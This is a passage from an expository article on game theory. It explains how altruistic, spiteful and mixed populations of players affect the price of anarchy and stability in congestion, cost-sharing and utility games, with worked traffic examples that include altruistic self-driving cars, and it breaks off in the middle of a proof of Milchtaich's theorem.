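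The second driver on the short road saves 5 minutes but delays the first driver by 10, so the equilibrium changes when α passes 1/2. The weight works like a toll, as it does with very large numbers of drivers. In *Tight Inefficiency Bounds for Perception-Parameterized Affine Congestion Games*, Kleer and Schäfer (2017) prove this for any finite number of players. The proof requires equal weights, because players with different weights would each need a different mixture.

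The potential also explains Chen and Kempe's bound of 1/α. With very many drivers, the mixture is always between α times the total travel time and the total travel time itself. The mixture is at its lowest in equilibrium, so its equilibrium value is at most its value at the optimum, which is at most the optimal total travel time. The equilibrium total travel time is therefore at most 1/α times the optimal one.

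### The smoothness method

The potential identifies one equilibrium, but a finite congestion game can have several, some of them much worse. To bound them all at once, Chen and colleagues adapted a method that Tim Roughgarden introduced in 2009 for selfish players, called smoothness. It has four steps:

1. Take any equilibrium and any player, and suppose that this player alone switches to their choice at the optimum. By the definition of equilibrium, the switch can't lower the player's weighted cost. Hence the player's present cost is at most their cost after the switch, plus α times the resulting rise in the others' costs.
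2. Add up these inequalities for all the players. The left side is now the total cost of the equilibrium. The right side adds up the effects of separate, imaginary switches, each starting from the equilibrium.
3. Find two numbers, A and B, with B below 1, such that the right side is never more than A × (cost of the optimum) + B × (cost of the equilibrium). They must work for every game of the kind in question.
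4. Move the B term to the left. The cost of the equilibrium is then at most A/(1 − B) times the cost of the optimum.

The third step is usually the hardest. In a linear congestion game, the cost of using a resource rises in a straight line with the number of users. Chen and colleagues show that any such game can be rewritten so that the cost of a resource to each user equals the number of players using it.

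Suppose x players use a resource in equilibrium and y players use it at the optimum. Each of the y players who switches to it would pay at most x + 1 and cost each of the x players there 1 more, which adds at most αx. Each of the x players who leaves would save the other x − 1 players 1 each. Altogether, the resource contributes at most

((1 + α)x + 1)y − αx(x − 1)

to the right side. For all whole numbers x and y, this is no more than (5 + 4α)/3 × y² + (1 − α)/3 × x². The total cost of the resource is y² at the optimum and x² in equilibrium, so A = (5 + 4α)/3 and B = (1 − α)/3. The price of anarchy is therefore at most

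(5 + 4α)/(2 + α).

Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues first proved this bound in 2010, for equilibria in pure strategies.

The smoothness proof covers more than pure strategies, because its first step compares a player's behaviour with one fixed alternative that doesn't depend on what the others are doing. The inequality therefore still holds on average if the players choose at random or all follow a shared signal, such as recommendations from the same navigation app. Game theorists call the most general outcomes of this kind coarse correlated equilibria.

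The proof also covers players who learn by playing the same game many times. Many simple learning rules make each player's own weighted cost about as low, on average, as if they had made the best single choice every time. When all players achieve this, the average total cost satisfies the same bound, plus an error that disappears as their learning improves. Chen and colleagues call the best bound this method can prove the "robust" price of anarchy.

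### Results for four kinds of game

The table gives the main results for players with equal weights between 0 and 1. H_n is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, where n is the number of players.

| Game | Price of anarchy | For α = 0, 0.5 and 1 | Price of stability, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear congestion: players choose sets of resources that cost more as more players use them | (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) | 2.5, 2.8, 3 | 2/(1 + α) |
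| One resource each: all players choose one from the same list, with linear costs | 4/(3 + α), pure strategies only | 1.33, 1.14, 1 | 4/(3 + α) |
| Shared costs: the users of a facility split its fixed cost equally | n/(1 − α) | n, 2n, unlimited | (1 − α)H_n + α |
| Valid utility games: welfare depends on which resources at least one player has chosen | 2 | 2, 2, 2 | None given |

Altruism raises the price of anarchy in two of these games, lowers it in one and leaves it unchanged in the other. In the two games where it raises the price of anarchy, it lowers the bound on the price of stability. Chen and colleagues explain that switching may harm many other players, so altruists accept outcomes that selfish players would abandon. The set of equilibria can then grow to include both better and worse ones.

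### Linear congestion games

An example from Chen and colleagues with α = 0.5 shows how altruists get stuck. Three commuters share six streets, three narrow and three wide. Travelling along a narrow street takes 1.5 minutes times the number of commuters on it, and a wide street takes 1 minute times that number. Each commuter can take a direct route, with one narrow and one wide street, or an indirect route, with two narrow streets and one wide one.

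If everyone takes the direct route, nobody shares a street, and each trip takes 2.5 minutes. If everyone takes the indirect route, two commuters share each narrow street, and each trip takes 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 minutes. The total is then 21 minutes, 2.8 times the optimum of 7.5.

A commuter who switches alone to the direct route needs 6.5 minutes, because others are already using both of its streets. The switch saves the commuter 0.5 minutes. It also delays others by 4 minutes on the streets the commuter joins and saves others 3 minutes on the streets the commuter leaves, for a net harm of 1 minute. A selfish commuter would switch. A commuter with a weight of 0.5 counts that harm as 0.5 minutes, which equals the time saved, and so has no reason to switch.

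At α = 1 the bound is 3, so even fully altruistic players can be stuck with a total cost three times the optimum when no player can lower it by changing route alone.

The bound on the best equilibrium's cost improves as the weight α rises. In a linear congestion game, the mixed potential lies between (1 + α)/2 times the total cost and the total cost itself, so the equilibrium that minimizes the potential has a total cost of at most 2/(1 + α) times the optimum. Kleer and Schäfer sharpened this bound to (√3 + 1)/(√3 + α) and showed that some games come arbitrarily close to it. The sharper bound falls from 1.58 for selfish players to 1.22 at a weight of 0.5 and 1 for full altruists.

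Slight spite has the opposite effect on both measures. Kleer and Schäfer found that the price of anarchy is lowest at a weight of about −0.375, where it falls from 2.5 to about 2.15, while the price of stability rises from 1.58 to 2.01. A player with this weight acts like a selfish one who pays a fixed toll on every resource, equal to about 0.6 times the extra cost each user adds. A toll on each street makes long routes less attractive, and the worst equilibrium for the commuters requires everyone to take the longer route.

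Strong spite removes the benefit because, at α = −1, the delay a player inflicts on others exactly makes up for the delay they suffer, so crowding no longer matters to them. Ten players could then all use the same one of ten identical servers, for a total delay of 100 instead of 10. *Price of anarchy in congestion games with altruistic/spiteful players* (2020) gives the upper bound for strongly spiteful players that Kleer and Schäfer had left open. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) shows how to calculate the exact price of anarchy with a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, which can avoid the need for a new proof. It does this for 20 players with weights from −1 to 1.

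### One resource each

Altruism helps when each player needs only one resource and all have the same options, as when people choose a server for a computing job. Suppose two players choose between a server whose cost to each user equals the number of players on it and another that always costs 2 + α. If both use the first, each pays 2. A player who moves to the other pays α more and saves the remaining player 1, which the mover values at α, so neither gains by moving. The total is 4, while the optimum, with one player on each server, costs 3 + α. The ratio of these totals, 4/(3 + α), falls as α rises, and no pure-strategy equilibrium in a game of this kind has a higher ratio.

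Full altruists always reach the optimum here, because if one server has too many users and another too few, moving a single player lowers the total. In the commuters' game, by contrast, no commuter could lower the total alone.

The improvement disappears if the players randomise. Suppose ten players each pick one of ten identical servers at random. Some servers will have several users and others none, and the expected total cost is 19, compared with 10 if each player had their own server. If a player expects the others to choose at random, every server looks equally good, so random choice is an equilibrium at any weight. Bounds proved by the smoothness method also apply to random choices, so the method can't prove a bound as low as 4/(3 + α).

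### The shared-cost trap

In cost-sharing games, the price of anarchy grows without limit as α approaches 1. Suppose two players each need a facility and can choose one that costs 1 or one that costs 4. The users of a facility split its cost. Both players have a weight of α = 0.5 and are using the expensive facility, paying 2 each.

A player who leaves alone would pay 1 for the cheap facility, and the other would pay all 4 for the expensive one. The leaver's weighted cost is 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 before the switch and 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 after it, so neither player has a reason to leave. Together they pay 4, although sharing the cheap facility would cost them 1 in total.

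Selfish players would leave, since 1 is less than 2. They stay at an expensive facility only if their half of its cost is at most 1, so the total cost for two selfish players is never more than twice the optimum.

If one player leaves alone, the total cost rises from 4 to 5, because the other player still needs the expensive facility. A selfish player who leaves saves only by shifting a share of the bill to the other player, and this becomes less attractive the more a player cares about the other. At α = 1, only the total matters, so two full altruists could be stuck at a facility that costs 100, because leaving alone would raise the total to 101.

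The worst equilibrium gets worse as the number of players grows. At a weight of 0.5, ten players can be stuck at a facility that costs 20 when another costs 1. A player who left would save 1 but raise the total bill of the other nine from 18 to 20, and at this weight the two effects cancel. For these games, the smoothness method gives A = n and B = α, so the equilibrium cost is at most n/(1 − α) times the optimal cost. The examples reach this bound exactly.

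Both players using the cheap facility is also an equilibrium, and two players at the expensive facility could reach it by agreeing to move together. Altruism makes such good equilibria easier to keep. A facility that costs c and has k users adds c × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) to Rosenthal's potential, which is at least c and at most H_n × c, where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. Giving this potential weight 1 − α and the total cost weight α lowers the upper limit to ((1 − α)H_n + α) × c, so the price of stability is at most (1 − α)H_n + α. For ten players, this bound falls from 2.93 at α = 0 to 1.96 at α = 0.5.

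### Valid utility games

In valid utility games, the last kind in the table, players choose resources to gain something, as firms do when deciding where to open branches. The computer scientist Adrian Vetta defined these games in 2002. Welfare depends only on which resources at least one player has chosen, and a new resource adds no more welfare to a set than to a smaller set within it. Each player earns at least what their choice adds to welfare, and together the players earn no more than the total welfare.

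Vetta proved that selfish players always get at least half of the best possible welfare, and Chen and colleagues proved the same for altruists of any weight. The proof requires only that each player value their choice at no less than what it adds to welfare. A selfish player's payoff is at least this amount, and a full altruist values the choice at exactly this amount, so the same bound holds for both and for every weight in between.

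An example adapted from Chen and colleagues shows why altruism can't improve on it. Rosa can open a clinic in the north village or the south village and earns 1 in either. Tom can open one in the north village or do nothing, and earns 1 only if he is in the north and Rosa is in the south. Welfare is the number of villages with a clinic. If Rosa is in the north and Tom does nothing, welfare is 1, although 2 is possible. Neither has a reason to move, whatever their weight, because moving alone would change neither their own payoff nor welfare.

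### What the bounds say about typical play

The price of anarchy of a kind of game is the ratio in its worst game. In linear congestion games it rises from 2.5 for selfish players to 3 for full altruists, but the worst game is different in each case, and altruism may still improve any particular game. For example, the three drivers choosing between a short and a wide road reach the optimum once their weight is above one half.

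Kleer and Schäfer show that if every equilibrium among full altruists is optimal in a group of congestion games, the price of anarchy for the group never rises as α goes from 0 to 1. The condition holds for players who travel between the same two points on a series-parallel network, which consists only of roads joined end to end or side by side. The network with the instant link that slowed down the 200 commuters isn't series-parallel, because the link connects two parallel routes in the middle.

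The effect of altruism also depends on the number of players. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (2019) confirms that when players are few, charging each one for the full delay they cause, which has the same effect as α = 1, makes the best equilibrium optimal but the worst case worse than with no toll. Yet Reshef Meir and David Parkes found in 2016 that with many players, equilibria under such tolls are close to optimal. The two results differ because the worst-case examples use a different network for each number of players. On a fixed network, each player's effect shrinks as more join, and the game becomes more like traffic with very many drivers, where altruism helps.

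The starting point can also matter, since two altruists who start at the cheap facility will never pay for the expensive one. Whether a bad equilibrium survives small disturbances is a separate question. Chen and colleagues know of no systematic study of whether altruism makes real systems of this kind better or worse. They attribute this to the number of variables a researcher would have to control. They have only the impression that apparently altruistic behaviour, such as care for the environment, often has good results.

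## Populations that mix selfish and altruistic players

Suppose that a share p of the drivers on the two roads between the same towns are full altruists (α = 1) and the rest are selfish. The wide road still takes an hour, and the short road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it.

Selfish drivers take the short road, which never takes more than an hour. If p is at most 1/2, they fill at least half of it. An altruist who joined them would count its travel time twice, once for the trip and once for the delay to others, which makes at least an hour. The altruists therefore take the wide road, and the total travel time is

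(1 − p)² + p.

The total reaches its optimum of 3/4 at p = 1/2. Any further altruists replace selfish drivers on the short road, so the total does not change. *Modeling and Analysis of Heterogeneous Traffic Networks with Anarchists and Socialist Traffic* (2019) gives the equivalent formula for the price of anarchy, which falls from 4/3 to 1.

| Share of altruists | Selfish drivers' time | Altruists' time | Average time |
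|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 minutes | – | 60 minutes |
| 1/4 | 45 minutes | 60 minutes | 48.75 minutes |
| 1/2 | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 3/4 | 30 minutes | 30 or 60 minutes | 45 minutes |

If all drivers instead had a weight of 1/4, the average trip would take 50.4 minutes, so the same total altruism saves slightly more time when it is concentrated in a quarter of the drivers. However, the same quarter then lose 15 minutes on every trip, much as the altruistic fisher gave up the catch to a selfish neighbour. Drivers with equal weights are indifferent between the two roads, so they could take turns on the slow one.

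If these altruists are a tenth of the drivers, the short road takes 54 minutes. A weight of 1/9 on the delay they cause others is then enough to make that count as an hour to them, so they don't need a weight of 1.

### When an equilibrium exists

With very many drivers, an equilibrium always exists, whatever their weights. With a few players who each noticeably affect the others, a pure-strategy equilibrium may not exist. Hoefer and Skopalik's *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* gives an example without one, in which three selfish players and one full altruist choose between two identical servers. Each player's delay is 4 when alone on a server, 8 when two players share it, 9 when three do and 11 when all four do.

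If two players use each server, each player's delay is 8 and the total is 32. The altruist then switches servers, because three players with a delay of 9 and one with a delay of 4 have a total of 31. A selfish player on the crowded server can then cut its own delay from 9 to 8 by moving to the other server, which restores the even split. Since any player would also leave a server shared by all four, no assignment of players to servers is stable.

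The cause is that the delay grows unevenly. The second user of a server adds 12 to the total delay and the third adds only 11, so an altruist may prefer the busier server. If each new user raises the delay by at least as much as the one before, this can't happen, and games in which each player chooses one resource always have a pure equilibrium.

When delays rise in a straight line, an equilibrium exists for any weights and any sets of resources. This is surprising, since the potential function for altruists was a mixture that depended on their common weight. Hoefer and Skopalik found a function that works for all of them. Suppose a resource's delay is k × (number of users) + b, and player i joins x others there. The player's own delay is k(x + 1) + b and the harm to the others is kx, so the weighted cost is

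(1 + α_i)kx + k + b.

Dividing player i's cost by 1 + α_i doesn't change the player's choices, and gives kx + (k + b)/(1 + α_i). The part that depends on the other players, kx, is now the same for everyone. The potential is therefore the sum of k for every pair of players who share a resource and (k + b)/(1 + α_i) for every player on it. Like Rosenthal's potential, it falls with every switch that benefits a player.

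| Game with unequal weights | Pure equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Straight-line delays, any sets of resources | Always exists |
| One resource each, delays that rise ever faster | Always exists, and is quick to find |
| One resource each, same options for all, other delays | May not exist; quick to check if all players are selfish or full altruists |
| One resource each, different options, other delays | May not exist; hard to check |
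| Routes through a network, delays that rise with the square of traffic | May not exist; hard to check |

"Hard" means NP-hard, so a fast method for every such game would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems where none is known. The quick check in the third row works because only four numbers determine whether an assignment is an equilibrium. The longest delay of any selfish player must not exceed the shortest delay a selfish player would face after moving. The same must hold for altruists, using their version of the delay. The algorithm tries each possible set of four values and fills the servers one by one.

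Hoefer and Skopalik also asked how many players a planner would have to turn into altruists before some optimum became an equilibrium. When each player picks one resource and all players have the same options, a computer can find this number quickly. When players choose routes through a network, even approximating it within any constant factor is NP-hard.

### How bad the worst equilibrium can be

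For games with one resource each, the same options and linear costs, Chen and colleagues proved that the price of anarchy in pure strategies is at most

(4 − 2p)/(3 − p)

if a share p of the players are full altruists and the rest are selfish. The limit falls from 4/3 with no altruists to 1.2 at p = 1/2 and 1 at p = 1. Here concentrated altruism comes with a slightly weaker guarantee than the same amount spread evenly, since players who all have a weight of one half never do worse than 1.14.

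In linear congestion games, where players choose sets of resources, the smoothness method gives a limit that depends only on the largest weight, α_max, and the smallest, α_min. A player who imagines switching to a resource counts the harm there at no more than α_max, and counts the relief to those left behind at no less than α_min. Running through the same four steps as before gives

(5 + 2α_max + 2α_min)/(2 − α_max + 2α_min).

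When all players have the same weight, the bound reduces to the earlier one, which never exceeds 3. The bound rises to 7 if the population includes both selfish players and full altruists. This is only an upper limit, and a later proof lowers it for pure equilibria.

In cost-sharing games, Chen and colleagues' bound for unequal weights is n/(1 − α_max), so one player close to full altruism makes it uselessly large. In valid utility games, the bound stays at 2 for any mixture.

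### Different weights for different people

Aris Anagnostopoulos, Bart de Keijzer and colleagues studied congestion games with a separate weight w_ij for each pair of players. The table of weights is called a social context. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (Bilò, 2013) determines when such games have pure equilibria.

Suppose that Ada, Bo and Cem each choose one of two identical servers, whose delay equals the number of users. Ada puts a weight of 1 on Bo, Bo on Cem, and Cem on Ada, and all the other weights are 0. At least two of them must share a server. If Ada shares with Bo, she moves to Cem's server to avoid slowing Bo down. Cem then moves to Bo's server to avoid slowing Ada down, and Bo moves to Ada's to avoid slowing Cem down. Ada and Bo now share a server again, and the cycle repeats.

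Each of the three players would rather share with someone they don't care about, and their preferences form a cycle. Bilò proved that this can't happen in a linear congestion game if care is mutual (w_ij = w_ji) and nobody weighs another person above themselves. The potential then includes a term k(1 + w_ij) for every pair sharing a resource, which is the same for both players. If either condition fails, some three-player games have no pure equilibrium.

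He also found that the price of anarchy is exactly 17/3, or about 5.7, when all the weights lie between 0 and 1. This result covers players who give everybody the same weight, so it also replaces the upper bound of 7 for pure equilibria in mixed populations. The worst case occurs even when each player uses one resource and any two players care about each other either fully or not at all. If even one weight is above 1, the price of anarchy has no upper bound.

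When players care unevenly about one another, even the best equilibrium can be worse than it would be if they were all selfish. With mutual weights, the price of stability, which compares the best equilibrium with the optimum, is at most 2, and in some games it is at least 1.7. Among selfish players it is at most 1.58.

### Altruists who lower welfare

All of these are worst cases, and they don't show whether adding altruists helps a given population. In *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024) studied this question for a very large population in which everyone either cooperates or defects and earns the average payoff against all the others. A selfish member picks the option that pays more. An altruist picks the option that raises average welfare, given what the rest are doing.

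In their example, two cooperators earn 21 each and two defectors 20 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns 1 and the defector 22. If a share u of the population cooperates, the average payoff is

18u² − 17u + 20.

The average payoff per player is 20 when nobody cooperates and 21 when everyone does, but it falls to about 16 when the share of cooperators is u = 17/36, or about 47%. Mixed pairs earn only 23 in total, compared with 40 or more for matched pairs, and they are most common when half the population cooperates.

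At the bottom of the dip, an altruist is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so this point is an equilibrium if at least 47% of the population are altruists. Welfare there is 20% lower than among selfish players. This equilibrium is fragile, because one more cooperator would make all the altruists prefer to cooperate. But altruists can lower welfare without it. If 60% of the population are altruists and all of them cooperate, the average payoff is 16.3, and no altruist wants to stop, because each additional defector would lower the average further. The altruists' cooperation gives a higher average payoff than universal defection only if they make up more than 94% of the population.

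Everyone defecting is an equilibrium too, so the altruists do this damage only if a great many of them start cooperating together.

Hill and colleagues proved that altruists can lower welfare in such games only if the welfare curve has this valley shape, which requires

R + P > S + T

in the notation of the prisoners' dilemma. They must also be numerous enough to reach the bottom of the valley. The herders' payoffs give 10 on both sides, so altruistic herders can only help. With payoffs of R = 3, S = 1, T = 6 and P = 2 the curve is a hill, and altruists climb it: the average payoff rises from 2 to 3.125 as their share grows to three quarters, and then stays there.

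### Altruistic cars among selfish drivers

Researchers have studied mixed populations most closely in traffic, partly because a company could program its self-driving cars to be altruistic while people keep driving selfishly. But selfish drivers may take up the space the altruists leave.

Brown and Marden (2019), in *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?*, give an example that can be applied to the 200 commuters with the instant link. In this version, each fixed stretch takes 10 minutes instead of 20, and an added direct road always takes 30. If everyone is selfish, 100 drivers use each stretch whose travel time depends on traffic, and every trip takes 20 minutes.

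Suppose half of the drivers are full altruists. On one of the old routes, an altruist's trip would take 20 minutes and delay the others by 10 minutes in total, so the 30-minute direct road is equally good to them. If the direct road were a few seconds faster, they would strictly prefer it. Once all the altruists take the direct road, all the selfish drivers use the link to combine the two stretches where travel time depends on traffic. Those stretches are as crowded as before, so selfish trips still take 20 minutes. Because the altruists' trips now take 30 minutes, total travel time rises from 4,000 minutes to 5,000.

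Brown and Marden studied tolls for drivers who differ in how much they mind paying. They proved that any toll formula that uses only conditions on the tolled road and improves the worst case over all networks must make traffic worse on some network.

Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, looked for conditions that one could check on a given network. An equilibrium has to satisfy two of them at once:

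- Every route that selfish drivers use takes the same time, and no other route is faster.
- Every route that altruists use adds the same amount to total travel time per extra car, and no other route adds less.

Travel time on each road has the form k × (traffic)ⁿ + b, with the same n for every road. If all routes take equally long when empty, altruists make no difference, however complicated the network is. An altruist multiplies the traffic-dependent part of the time by n + 1 and leaves b unchanged, so altruists and selfish drivers rank the routes in the same order.

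Altruists can't increase total travel time if no route ends up with more selfish drivers than it had before. The altruists could then restore the old traffic on every route, and their actual choice is at least as good. Yi and Wei proved that this always holds on parallel roads and on groups of parallel roads joined end to end.

Their condition for harm applies to small numbers of altruists and travel times that rise linearly with traffic. It compares the time an altruist adds on a new route with the time saved on the old routes after the selfish drivers adjust. Their test network shows how close these two amounts can be. In it, 1,000 drivers travel from S to T, and times are in minutes.

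| Road | Time when empty | Extra time if all 1,000 use it |
|---|---|---|
| S to A | 1 | 10 |
| A to T | 8 | 5 |
| S to B | 7 | 2 |
| B to T | 1 | 5 |
| A to B | 1 | 3 |
| S to T directly | 18.3 | 1 |

When all drivers are selfish, each trip takes 13.89 minutes and nobody uses the direct road. The next table compares this with the case of 45 altruists.

| Route | Drivers, no altruists | Added to the total by one more driver | Drivers, 45 altruists | Time, 45 altruists |
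|---|---|---|---|---|
| S–A–T | 32 | 18.8 | 13 | 13.70 |
| S–B–T | 527 | 19.8 | 492 | 13.70 |
| S–A–B–T | 441 | 24.8 | 450 | 13.70 |
| Direct | 0 | 18.3 | 45 | 18.35 |

An altruist chooses the direct road because it adds the least to total travel time, 18.3 minutes. But as altruists leave the other routes, some selfish drivers move to the route through both A and B, which delays others the most, so each departure reduces the total time on the other routes by only 18.27 minutes. The selfish drivers save about 12 seconds each, the altruists lose almost four and a half minutes each, and the average time rises from 13.892 to 13.905 minutes.

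That is an increase of a tenth of one percent, and the first altruists do harm only if the empty direct road takes between 18.27 and 18.78 minutes. If the road is faster, they help, and if it is slower, they pick a route that selfish drivers already use, so nothing changes. In Yi and Wei's main experiment, the direct road takes 11 minutes plus up to 7 for traffic, and the average time falls from about 12.6 minutes with no altruists to 11.8 with only altruists.

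Yi and Wei proved that a central planner who steers all the altruistic cars reaches the same equilibrium as altruistic cars that decide separately, provided each extra car slows a road by at least as much as the one before. Their planner, like the separate cars, takes the selfish drivers' routes as given. A planner who anticipated how the selfish drivers would react could avoid the loss by sending the 45 cars along the old routes, which they would have taken if they were selfish.

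### Series-parallel networks

The networks in both harmful examples contain a link between two routes, which series-parallel networks lack. The effect of altruists on series-parallel networks is less clear from the literature. In *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Hill and Brown (2024) claim that altruists reduce congestion on these networks. However, Yi and Wei cite another paper by Hill and Brown for the statement that altruists increase total travel time on some of them.

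The difference lies in who may use which roads. In *The Tradeoff Between Altruism and Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (Hill and Brown), which Yi and Wei cite, the altruistic cars can use only some of the routes. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) shows the effect such a restriction can have on three parallel roads. One always takes 20 minutes, one takes a tenth of a minute for each driver on it, and one always takes 10 minutes but is closed to 100 of the 200 drivers.

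If all drivers are selfish, the 100 restricted drivers take the road whose travel time depends on traffic, the others take the 10-minute road, and everyone's trip takes 10 minutes. If the restricted drivers are altruists, they also count the delay they cause others, so they are equally willing to take the 20-minute road. If they do, selfish drivers can replace them on the traffic-dependent road, where the trip still takes 10 minutes. Total travel time then rises from 2,000 minutes to 3,000.

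Brown proved that total travel time can increase by at most one half on series-parallel networks with linear travel times, and that this maximum requires an even split between altruistic and selfish drivers. When all drivers are selfish, total travel time is at most a third above the optimum.

The 2024 theorem excludes such cases by requiring that everyone can use every route. Its conclusion can fail if even one turn is forbidden. Suppose the commuters' four stretches form two pairs of parallel roads joined end to end, and nobody may drive both fixed stretches in a row. The remaining routes are those of the network with the instant link, and the total again rises from 4,000 to 5,000. If the turn were allowed, the altruists could drive the two fixed stretches in 20 minutes and would do no harm.

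Even with every route open to everyone, the theorem seems to be too strong. Consider 1,000 drivers with these roads:

- The direct road takes 9.4 minutes plus 1 minute per 100 drivers.
- The other way passes through a village. The first half is either a main road, which takes 1 minute per 100 drivers, or a detour that always takes 9 minutes.
- The second half is either a valley road, which takes 2 minutes per 100 drivers, or a hill road, which takes 8.8 minutes plus 2 minutes per 100 drivers.

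This network is series-parallel. If all the drivers are selfish, 500 go directly and 500 take the main road, of whom 470 continue on the valley road and 30 on the hill road. Every trip takes 14.4 minutes, for a total of 14,400 minutes.

When there are 30 full altruists, they take the detour and then the hill road, a trip of 18.5 minutes. Each also adds 0.7 minutes in total to other people's trips, so an altruist counts this route as 19.2 minutes. They would count the direct road as 19.2 minutes too, and every other route as more. Because the main road is now quicker, 10 selfish drivers switch from the direct road to the second half of the other route. Selfish trips take 14.3 minutes. The total travel time is 970 × 14.3 + 30 × 18.5 = 14,426 minutes, which is higher than before.

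The error in the proof is the assumption that a road with fewer selfish drivers has less traffic. On the hill road, the number of selfish drivers falls from 30 to 5, but 30 altruists join them, so total traffic rises.

*Uncertainty in Multi-Commodity Routing Networks* (Sekar, Zheng and colleagues, 2017) proves a narrower result that agrees with this example. It studies drivers who overestimate congestion by a constant factor. When travel time rises linearly with traffic, this is equivalent to altruism, and a driver who counts congestion delay twice behaves like one with α = 1. If some drivers do this and the others are selfish, total travel time never rises on networks where every route has at least one road of its own, or on networks made of such parts joined end to end. The village network doesn't meet this condition, because its main road, detour, valley road and hill road each belong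 to two routes. The paper also proves that the selfish drivers gain on any series-parallel network, as they do here.

A carmaker would not know how many cars will be altruistic, or which routes will be open to them. Hill and Brown's paper on the tradeoff suggests programming an intermediate weight that balances two worst cases on series-parallel networks: how far total travel time can be above the optimum if every car has the weight, and how far it can rise above the selfish total if half of them do. When travel time grows linearly with traffic, the two are equal, at about 14.5%, with a weight of about 0.29. With full altruism, the first would be zero and the second 50%.

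## Why more altruism can leave everyone worse off

In a mixed population, altruists can do harm because selfish players take up the space the altruists leave. Altruism can also backfire when all players have the same weight, as in the shared-cost trap, where two altruists kept paying for an expensive facility because neither wanted to leave the other with the bill. Economists have found several other ways for altruism to backfire, only some of which require players to stay at an equilibrium they would probably leave.

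### Altruists who have to guess

Students graded on a curve are the economist Kenneth Corts's example in *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (2006). Suppose two students each decide whether to study for an exam, and their grades depend on how they do compared with each other. These payoffs illustrate the problem:

| | Second student: studies | Second student: doesn't study |
|---|---|---|
| **First student: studies** | 5, 5 | 6, 0 |
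| **First student: doesn't study** | 0, 6 | 4, 4 |

Two students get the same grades whether both study or neither does, but they learn more by studying. If only one studies, that student gets the top grade and the other fails.

A selfish student does better by studying whatever the other does, so both study and reach the optimum. If the second student doesn't study, studying raises the first student's payoff by 2 and lowers the second's by 4. An altruist counts both effects, so once the weight on the other's payoff reaches 1/2, it is also an equilibrium for neither to study. Both studying is still an equilibrium, but the students may not reach it if each fears that the other won't study.

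Tilley's fully altruistic players, who cared only that their choices matched, had the same difficulty. Philosophers had already raised it as an objection to act utilitarianism, the view that each person should do whatever has the best consequences for everyone. In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), Donald Regan imagines two people who can each push a button. The world gains 10 units of value if both push, 6 if neither does, and 0 if only one does. If neither pushes, each has done the best they could given the other's choice, but the outcome is 4 units worse than if both had pushed. Allan Gibbard had made a similar point in 1965. Regan proposed that people first find out who else is willing to cooperate, and then do their part in the best plan for that group.

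Talking would also help the students. If they agreed to study, neither would have a reason to break the agreement. The harm therefore depends on poor communication or on a bad starting point.

Corts also argued that altruism can lower welfare even without a coordination problem, if players value their own payoffs more than other players'. The condition matters because an optimum is always an equilibrium when players weigh everyone's payoffs equally. Suppose two farmers, Ines and Omar, use the same spring. Ines can dig a channel to Omar's land, and Omar can grow beans or rice, which needs more water. Ines's payoff comes first in each cell of the table.

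| | Omar: beans | Omar: rice |
|---|---|---|
| **Ines: no channel** | 10, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Ines: channel** | 9, 5 | 2, 9 |

If both are selfish, Ines doesn't dig and Omar grows beans, for a total of 12. If each gives the other's payoff a weight of 1/2, Ines digs whatever Omar grows. Omar then switches to rice, because he gains 4 and counts Ines's loss of 7 as only 3.5. Digging and rice is the only equilibrium, with a total of 11. If both were fully altruistic, Ines would dig and Omar would grow beans, for a total of 14. The harm occurs for weights between 1/3, which is enough to make Ines dig, and 4/7, which would be enough to stop Omar from growing rice.

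In this example, altruism lowers the total payoff, but Omar gains. If the game and the equilibrium are symmetric across players, every player is worse off when the total falls.

### Tipping points

The herders' assurance game, in which a large herd earns 9 instead of 11 next to a small one, has such an equilibrium. In it, each selfish herder keeps a small herd with probability 1/2 and earns 4.5 on average. If both herders have a weight of 0.05, the probability falls to 0.26 and the average profit to 2.2.

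This happens because altruism makes the small herd more attractive, so the neighbour has to be less likely to keep a small herd for the two herd sizes to be equally attractive again.

However, nothing would push real herders from 0.5 down to 0.26, because the mixed equilibrium is a tipping point between the two pure ones. The best reply is a small herd if the neighbour's probability of keeping a small herd is even slightly above the equilibrium value, and a large herd if it is slightly below. Altruistic herders who start at 0.5 are above the new tipping point, so they both end up with small herds and earn 10. Altruism lowers their profit only if they somehow stay exactly at the mixed equilibrium as it moves.

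### Milchtaich's theorem

Milchtaich proved that this connection between harm and instability holds for a very wide range of symmetric games, in which all players have the same options and payoffs. The proof covers equilibria in which all players use the same strategy.

Take two players who both use strategy y, and let g_α(x, y) be the weighted payoff of a player who uses x against y. The strategy y is stable if, for every other strategy x close to it,

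g_α(x, x) − g_α(y, x) + g_α(x, y) − g_α(y, y) < 0.

The inequality means that a player who thinks the opponent is equally likely to use x or y does better with y. If it is reversed for every nearby x, y is definitely unstable. With more players, y is stable if players switching from y to x one at a time would lose on average by switching.

Suppose the common weight rises gradually and the equilibrium strategy changes gradually with it. If the strategy is stable all along the path, every player's material payoff rises. If it is only weakly stable, meaning that the sum above may also be zero, the payoff rises or stays the same. If it is definitely unstable all along the path, the payoff falls.

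For two players, the idea of the proof takes a few lines. Let y be the equilibrium strategy at weight α, and x the one at a slightly higher weight β, which is still below 1. Write g for the material payoff and define two quantities:

W = g(x, x) − g(y, y), what each player gains if both switch from y to x;

K = g(x, y) − g(y, x), how much better x does than y when the two meet.

Writing out the weighted payoffs turns the sum in the stability condition into (1 + α)W + (1 − α)K. The proof then goes as follows:

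1. Since y is stable at α, (1 + α)W + (1 − α)K < 0.
2. Since x is stable at β, switching from x back to y must fail the same test, so (1 + β)W + (1 − β)K > 0.
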